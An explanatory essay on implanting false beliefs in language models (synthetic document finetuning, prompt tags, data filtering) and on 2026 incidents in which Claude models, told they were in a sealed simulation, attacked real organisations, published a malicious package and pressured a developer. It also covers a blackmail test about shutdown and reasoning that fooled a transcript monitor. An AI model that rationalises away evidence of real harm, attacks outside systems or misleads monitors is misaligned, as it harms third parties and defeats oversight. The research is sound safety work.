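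Evan Hubinger and Adam Shimi's LCDT is a decision theory in which an agent chooses as if its decisions had no influence on other agents. Suppose a message would persuade an operator to release resources. An agent using LCDT can believe that the operator exists and predict their usual behaviour, but when it compares plans, it assumes the operator is equally likely to release the resources whether or not it sends the message. It sees no benefit in persuading or deceiving anyone. The assumption is false, since people do respond to what the agent does, but it is part of how the agent chooses, so evidence against it doesn't remove it. The designer also needs a way to identify the agents in the system's model of the world, which is much like the problem of identifying an outside world in a program. And the assumption covers only agents, so the system could still plan to use a power grid or another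 computer.

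## Can disbelief in the outside world be trained into a language model?

A designer can't set a language model's credence in the outside world to zero, because the model has no list of hypotheses with a probability for each. It is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes gradually to improve its text predictions. None of these parameters is the model's credence in an operator. The designer can only train the model on text that supports a false belief, or remove the text from which it would learn the true one.

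Neither method produces a permanent zero, because later training can change the same parameters. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts* reports that training a 3-billion-parameter model on false facts changed its beliefs about related matters, as expected, but also control beliefs that should have stayed the same. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the control beliefs were more stable, but the related beliefs didn't always change much. The practical question is therefore how firmly a designer can implant a false belief or how reliably they can exclude a true one.

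### Implanting a false fact

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe a method that trains a model on thousands of invented documents, all of which take a false claim for granted. Finetuning is further training of a model that already works. One of their false claims was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The method has five steps:

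1. The researchers write a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, and draw a set of key facts from it.
2. For each key fact, a language model lists the kinds of document that might mention it, and then more specific ideas for each kind.
3. The language model writes several documents for each idea.
4. It criticises and revises each document to make it more realistic and consistent.
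5. The researchers finetune the target model on these documents as if they were part of its original training text.

Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step greatly strengthened the implanted beliefs. They later found that, because of a bug, the language model had written its first drafts without the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

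The researchers tested 12 false claims, mostly on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 40,000 documents. The finetuned model accepted most of the claims but not the most implausible ones. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve a physics problem. But when the researchers showed it descriptions of that law and the real inverse square law and asked which was more likely to be true, it picked the real one.

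A sandbox agent with a belief like this would act on it until something prompted the agent to compare it with the truth. Wang and colleagues expect this to be a risk in real use, where an agent working on a long task might find evidence for the truth, think about it and drop the false belief. They add that some uses don't require a firm belief. If the aim is to make a hostile model easier to monitor, it may be enough to leave the model unsure about its situation.

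### Measuring how deep a belief goes

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked whether implanted facts behave like facts that a model learned in its original training. They used three kinds of test:

- **Generality.** Does the model use the claim in related tasks? A model that thinks cakes bake at 450°F should program a smart oven accordingly, and should take the higher temperature into account when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget.
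- **Robustness.** Does the belief survive criticism? In one test, the researchers told the model that its recent finetuning had included something false, and asked it to answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns of conversation.
- **Internal representation.** Does the model's internal activity look the same for the implanted claim as for true statements? To find out, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity and sorts true statements from false ones.

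They compared three ways of implanting 24 false claims, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. The first was prompting, using the most effective of 20 persuasive sets of instructions they wrote. The second was AlphaEdit, which alters selected parameters to replace one association with another, such as "350°F" with "450°F". The third was synthetic document finetuning, which trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents and as many ordinary web pages.

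AlphaEdit did badly throughout. It often changed one consequence of a claim without producing a coherent belief. Prompted models used the false claims in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. Finetuned models used the claims and defended them, unless the claims contradicted basic knowledge. The table shows the finetuned models' results for four kinds of falsehood.

| Kind of false claim | Example | When challenged | Stricter probe |
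|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Mostly kept | Missed every claim |
| Event before the training data ends | Kansas voters approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022 | Mostly kept | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly kept | Detected |
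| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often abandoned | Detected |

A standard probe, trained only on ordinary facts, classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did the same for models given the claims in a prompt, even though those models dropped the claims under pressure, so passing this test is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

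For the stricter probe in the table, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and included 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each topic. The probe may detect a false claim without detecting disbelief. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe used traces of this difference.

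Training on more varied documents helps instill belief in the least plausible claims. For one egregious claim, the belief rate on open questions fell from 80% to 50% when the model was trained repeatedly on 2,000 documents instead of on 40,000 different ones, with the same total amount of training. For more plausible claims, using far fewer documents did not weaken the belief.

Giving a model more time to think made little difference. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens (words or word fragments) of reasoning. On the topics they tested, it changed sides partway through in at most 10% of cases. They suggest that models may not have learned to question their own beliefs, which future training could change.

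Slocum and colleagues put a notice on every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice made only egregious claims harder to implant. However, when they trained a model on conversations in which it was instructed to pretend that a claim was true, the model did not believe the claim afterwards. They think this training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary beliefs.

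Contrary evidence weakened the implanted belief more than argument did. In one test, the model appeared to run a web search that returned a detailed account of the truth, and its belief in the false claim fell substantially. A search result supporting the falsehood had a similarly strong effect on a model with no implanted belief, so the change may show only that models trust authoritative documents. Either way, the finetuned model changed its belief in response to evidence, which an agent with zero prior credence in the truth would not have done.

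### One model for many false facts

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new round of training for each set of false beliefs. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt.

The researchers generated about 10,000 false claims and a set of synthetic documents for each. They trained the model to write a document that assumed the claim in the tag was true. They included some true claims so that the tag wouldn't signal a falsehood. They also included ordinary requests with an empty or irrelevant tag, so that the model would otherwise behave normally. They then put a new claim in the tag and tested the model as an ordinary chatbot.

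The main measure is the belief rate, the share of responses that act on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt. On simple questions about new claims, Qwen3-8B's belief rate was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 claims, and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 claims, each tenfold increase added about 0.1 on average.

A belief rate of 0.86 is far from certainty. If each response had an independent 14% chance of failing, about 95% of conversations with 20 relevant responses would contain at least one failure. Failures probably cluster on particular claims, so some claims would fail much less often than this and others much more often. The new claims also came from the same generator as the training claims. After training on 4,000 claims, the belief rate was about 0.6 on false claims from two public datasets, compared with about 0.76 on claims from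 the generator.

The beliefs were weaker when challenged. In one test, a user told the model twice that its answer was wrong and that authoritative sources contradicted it. The original model still asserted the false claim in 0.6% of conversations and the trained model in 47%. Models finetuned on a single claim kept their beliefs more often in tests of this kind. The tag also worked less well for events that happened after the training data ended. The model had no earlier knowledge of these events, so it tended to attribute them to the prompt.

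Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for acting on the claim and never mentioning the tag, even in its written reasoning. The share of claims that survived both rebuttals rose to 55%. But this training rewarded the same behaviour that the belief rate measures, so the researchers warn that the model might learn to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claim any more than before. In one failed run, the model scored a perfect belief rate while its reasoning shrank to almost nothing.

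### Looking for signs of disbelief

Because of this problem, Sutradhar and Roger also looked inside the model with a tool called the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in the middle of the network into the words it is pushing the model towards. At each point, they counted how many of the top ten words were "false", "wrong", "mistaken" or something similar.

In the original model, this count averaged 0.534 just after a false claim in the tag and 0.007 just after a true one. After the main training, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010, so the model showed almost no sign of treating the false claim differently from a true one.

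This fits with the model believing the claims, but training could also have made it less likely to register falsehoods in general. On a separate set of untagged false statements in the prompt, the count was 1.74 for the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 for the trained ones. Refitting the lens to each trained model gave the same overall result, so a badly calibrated lens probably doesn't explain the drop. Before reinforcement learning, though, the count did not predict which claims would survive the two rebuttals.

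Sutradhar and Roger say a model "believes" a claim if it behaves as if the claim were true. Wang and colleagues use a similar definition and say it is uncertain whether language models have beliefs in a meaningful sense. Van Fraassen's distinction applies here too, since a model might use an implanted claim in all its reasoning without believing it. For a designer who cares only about what the model does, the distinction matters if the model would stop acting on the claim once it had enough to gain.

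Belief in a claim about the model's own situation is especially hard to establish. Sutradhar and Roger tested such a claim on a model with 27 billion parameters that played a company's email assistant. The assistant learned that an executive was about to shut it down, and it could blackmail him over an affair. It blackmailed him in 13 of 120 runs with no added claim, in 8 of 120 when the tag contained the claim that the deployment was real, and in 20 of 120 when the same text was in the user's message. The researchers found no clear effect, and they don't claim that the model believed the text in the tag. The model had rarely suspected a test even without the tag, so the tag had little suspicion to remove.

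Model size may also matter. Slocum and colleagues found that beliefs implanted by finetuning were as strong or stronger in larger models, up to 72 billion parameters. With the tag method, the 27-billion-parameter model went along with about 90% of new claims. It did this without mentioning the prompt at most 20% of the time, so it was mostly following the tag as an instruction.

### What kind of falsehood is "there is no outside world"?

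The false claims in these studies were about particular things in the world, such as gravity, cakes and elections. None of the studies tried to implant the claim that there is no outside world.

The claim that nothing exists outside the sandbox would almost certainly be egregious for a model trained on human writing, because it would make nearly every document the model had learned from false. By comparison, a world with an inverse cube law of gravity could still have the same recipes and most of the same history. Slocum and colleagues implanted isolated facts, and they say it remains to be seen whether the method works for large systems of connected beliefs.

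The synthetic documents would also undermine the claim that nothing exists outside the sandbox, since a newspaper article, for example, implies a newspaper and readers outside it. This is a serious problem because Slocum and colleagues found that documents work best when they are consistent with the universe context and support it directly, and that realism matters much less. The designer could use documents that might exist inside the sandbox, such as records kept by its inhabitants. But the model might treat these as fiction and learn to play an agent in a sandbox without changing its ordinary beliefs.

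Implanting even a modest falsehood can make a model more likely to treat invented things as real. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.008. The average was 0.343 in models finetuned on a single false claim and 0.116 in the model trained with the tag. Their confidence in things that really exist stayed about the same. A designer who trained a model to believe that its sandbox was the whole universe might therefore also make it more credulous about what the sandbox contained.

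A narrower claim, such as "This computer has no network connection", would be easier to implant because, like a claim about an event after the end of the training data, it contradicts nothing the model has learned. A model that believed this would have less reason to look for ways to use the network. But it would still know that the outside world exists, and a single successful connection would be strong evidence that the claim was false.

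### Keeping the model ignorant

A designer could try to keep a model from learning about the outside world, instead of teaching it that the outside world doesn't exist. The model would then be more like the unaware agent than the agent with a zero prior.

Jacob Cannell's 2010 LessWrong post, *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, proposed raising a community of human-like AIs in a virtual world, without any knowledge of ours. They would believe that they were human, which would be rational given their evidence. The designer would control what the AIs saw and would not need to tamper with their priors.

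An AI in Cannell's world could still come up with the idea that it lived in a simulation, as people have done without contact with anything outside their universe. Unless its prior ruled that idea out, a fault in the virtual world could then count as evidence for the idea. Kaj_Sotala's doubts about how useful such an ignorant AI could be also apply here, and giving it work from outside would start to teach it about the outside world.

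A language model that learns from human writing can't avoid learning about the outside world, but a designer can remove particular subjects from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data. The filtered models resisted learning the missing material during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

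However, the filtered models could still use the dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Ignorance of the outside world would probably be just as fragile. Even if a designer removed every document about how people build, run and test AI systems, an operator could reveal the missing idea in a single careless message.

A model may also work out a missing fact from the text that remains. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues demonstrated this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), using models that are now old. They finetuned a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. If the unnamed city is about 340 km from London, 880 km from Berlin and 1,050 km from Madrid, no single distance identifies it, but only somewhere near Paris fits all three. The model could identify the city as Paris and answer further questions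 about it, without examples in its prompt or written reasoning. In other experiments, models worked out from individual coin tosses whether a coin was biased, and from pairs of numbers which function connected them. The models were unreliable at these inferences, especially when the model was small or the hidden structure was complex.

The model in the city experiment already knew about Paris and only had to connect the distances to it. An AI in Cannell's virtual world would have to invent the idea of an outside world before it could connect evidence to it. A language model with filtered training data would have an easier task than Cannell's AI, because it would still know about computers, programmers and experiments. It would only have to realise that it was part of an experiment.

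## What did models do when they were wrongly told they were in a sealed simulation?

The models mostly treated real systems as part of the exercise. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several of its Claude models had attacked outside organisations during security tests. The models had been told in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up made this false. The false claim had not been trained into them. These incidents are the closest thing to a field test of an agent that wrongly believes its sandbox is sealed.

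### The incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In these tests, a model has to find secret information, the "flag", on another machine in a fictional scenario. The prompts set no limits on where to look. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, some machines were connected to the internet. In six runs, models gained access to the systems of three real organisations.

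Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same company, and the model obtained some of that company's production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, and it then accessed a security company's database. In the remaining run, an internal research model broke into a third organisation's system. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's public products.

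In August, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, reports this case and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no others as serious. The evidence about what the models believed therefore comes from seven runs and from Anthropic's later experiments on the transcripts.

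### How each model read the signs

Mythos 5 noticed early on that it might be on the real internet, and reasoned that publishing the package there would be a real and unacceptable attack. It then convinced itself that the environment was simulated. It didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates it saw, although they were genuine. The systems also correctly gave the year as 2026, which Anthropic says the model took as proof that the environment was staged. In a later simulated test, a Claude model spelled out similar reasoning. It assumed that the real year was 2025, so certificates dated 2026 had to be fake.

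Mythos 5 never went back on its conclusion. When automated security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

After its target shut down, the internal research model generated about 50,000 tokens of reasoning while testing whether the internet was real. Some of the evidence suggested a simulation. For example, a well-known public data store was missing, and some replies arrived implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. Hundreds of actions later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped.

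Anthropic's first report treated this as an encouraging sign, but the model may have stopped by chance. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point for up to ten actions, the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays. If every stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the model would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and 94% within 500. But if the same reasoning carried over from one stretch to the next, the model might never stop.

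Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable from the test network and shared the fictional target's name. When Anthropic inserted questions into the transcript, the model said in 89% of its answers that the company was real and in 75% that the model itself had authorisation. Adding a record showing that the business was long established did not change the model's actions. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced how often it acted against the company from about 69% to 23%.

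The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated either. After accidentally making its target unreachable, it tried eight times to abandon its task, but a fault in the test software kept it running. It came to treat outside machines as part of the exercise. So only two of the four models acted on anything like a belief that they couldn't reach the real internet.

### How a positive prior can act like a zero prior

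None of these models had to assign exactly zero credence to being on the real internet to go wrong. Suppose an agent starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 that it is in a simulation, then sees five independent signs that its surroundings are real. The table shows how its odds change under three assumptions about how strong each sign is.

| Signs seen | Ten times likelier in reality | Twice as likely in reality | Equally likely in both |
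|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 to 1 for simulation | 10,000 to 1 for simulation | 10,000 to 1 for simulation |
| 1 | 1,000 to 1 for simulation | 5,000 to 1 for simulation | 10,000 to 1 for simulation |
| 3 | 10 to 1 for simulation | 1,250 to 1 for simulation | 10,000 to 1 for simulation |
| 5 | 10 to 1 for reality | about 310 to 1 for simulation | 10,000 to 1 for simulation |

If each sign is ten times more likely in reality than in a simulation, five of them are enough to overturn the prior. In the last column, the agent decides each time that a good simulation would have included the same sign, so its odds never move, however many signs it sees. Its prior gives the real world some credence, but its likelihoods make that prior have the same effect as zero credence. An agent that treats the year 2026 as a sign of staging does even worse, because evidence of reality moves its odds toward a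 simulation.

A perfect replica of the internet would contain all five signs, but it is a much more specific hypothesis than "a simulation" and needs its own prior. Suppose the prior odds are 9,999 for an ordinary test network, 1 for a perfect replica and 1 for the real internet, and each sign is ten times as likely in either of the last two as in the ordinary network. After five signs, the odds are about 0.1 to 1 to 1, so the agent should think it about as likely as not that it is on the real internet. The odds of a simulation would stay at 10,000 to 1 only if the agent had thought a perfect replica 10,000 times as likely as the real internet from the start. An agent that combines the ordinary network's high prior with the replica's likelihoods violates Bayes' rule.

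Some of Anthropic's measurements suggest that the models did something like this. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each output from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly called the evidence real after only 1% of its actions, described the output as part of the simulation after 72%, and ignored the question after the rest. For the internal research model's period of investigation, the copies judged 66% of the evidence to be a sign of reality, while the original model had attributed 31% to reality and 38% to simulation.

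The comparison is imperfect because the copies had not seen the earlier context. A model with good reason to expect a detailed replica could reasonably give realistic output less weight. But Mythos 5's only reason to expect one was a prompt that its own observations kept contradicting.

### False belief or disregard of the evidence?

Anthropic at first attributed the incidents to a false belief. The prompt had told the models they had no internet access, and security tests often contain realistic details, so Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for the models to mistake real systems for simulated ones. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to act as their developers intend.

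By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. The failings it now identified were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

The main evidence comes from edited transcripts. Researchers replayed them from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing its package, adding details that made its surroundings look more real. With these details, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without them.

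This is hard to explain if the false belief was all that drove the model's actions. A defender of the first account could reply that the model might say a target could be real while thinking it very unlikely. Also, after researchers added a line stating that the model had reached a live machine on the public internet, it never went on to publish the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Its beliefs therefore seem to have affected its actions somewhat, but only when it could no longer explain the evidence away.

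Mythos 5's answers to questions suggest that its plan sometimes biased its beliefs. In one exchange, it put the probability that its target was real at 5%. Asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most. Suppose the flag is worth 1 unit and harming a real organisation subtracts 40. At 5%, continuing has an expected value of 1 − 0.05 × 40 = −1, so the model should stop. At 1.5%, the expected value is 0.4, so it should continue. The question gave the model no new evidence about its target, so a Bayesian agent with these values would have kept its estimate at 5% and stopped.

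The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when researchers described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read (27% of answers, compared with 13% for ordinary questions). Anthropic considers this effect small, but it makes the model's stated belief less reliable evidence of what caused its actions.

In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, one of the tools used to interpret the model's internal activity produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. These tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

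The stated belief could mislead other systems, whether or not it was sincere. Anthropic tested a language-model monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated and so treated the actions as permitted. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

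### A British test without the false prompt

A separate incident shows that Mythos 5 could dismiss evidence that real people were involved even when it hadn't been told anything false about its internet access. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried unsuccessfully to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

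This time, the model didn't take the date as a sign that its environment was fake. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it reasoned that the year probably was 2026 and that the website it was using was real. But it appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the test, which would have let it accept the evidence about the website without believing that it was harming someone.

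Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in a simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often called its targets simulated and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5. These findings, which come from outside Anthropic, support the view that false belief is not the whole explanation. But AISI was studying its own incident, so its findings don't settle what happened in the earlier ones.

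Anthropic analysed the British case separately, and its replays suggest that a warning works much better before an attack starts than during it. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that a warning about real people, inserted in the model's notes before the attack began, cut the share of replays in which it attacked from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and explicit proof that the developers were real raised this only to 5%.

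Anthropic has also engaged METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate its four incidents. A METR report published on 5 November 2026 covers Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, not these incidents (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

### A prompt is not a prior

A statement in a prompt is closer to testimony than to a prior. An agent with a prior against the internet would apply it at every update, while a model that reads "you have no internet access" can doubt the statement, forget it or give something else more weight. In another of Anthropic's experiments, researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

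The model's stated beliefs also depended on how its history was stored. Late in the run, it almost never acknowledged a possible effect on the real world when asked. After the software condensed its transcript, it did so about 40% of the time, although nothing in its surroundings had changed. No single prior, updated by Bayes' rule on the same evidence, would produce that pattern.

Training may have given the models something more like a prior. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suggests that its models may therefore lean towards thinking they are in one when unsure. That lean could be reasonable in itself, since a model that found 999 of every 1,000 environments to be simulated would be right to start with odds of 999 to 1 that it was in a simulation. But in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour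 on the grounds that a website or program was simulated. It was right about the simulation in those cases, but the same habit would be dangerous whenever it was wrong.

Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning, but it tested a version of Mythos 5 trained on more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, including impossible tasks where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. That version reasoned with less bias, averaging about 2.8 in simulated tests on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The bias may therefore have come partly from the model's reluctance to give up, which would have given it a reason to prefer whichever belief let it continue.
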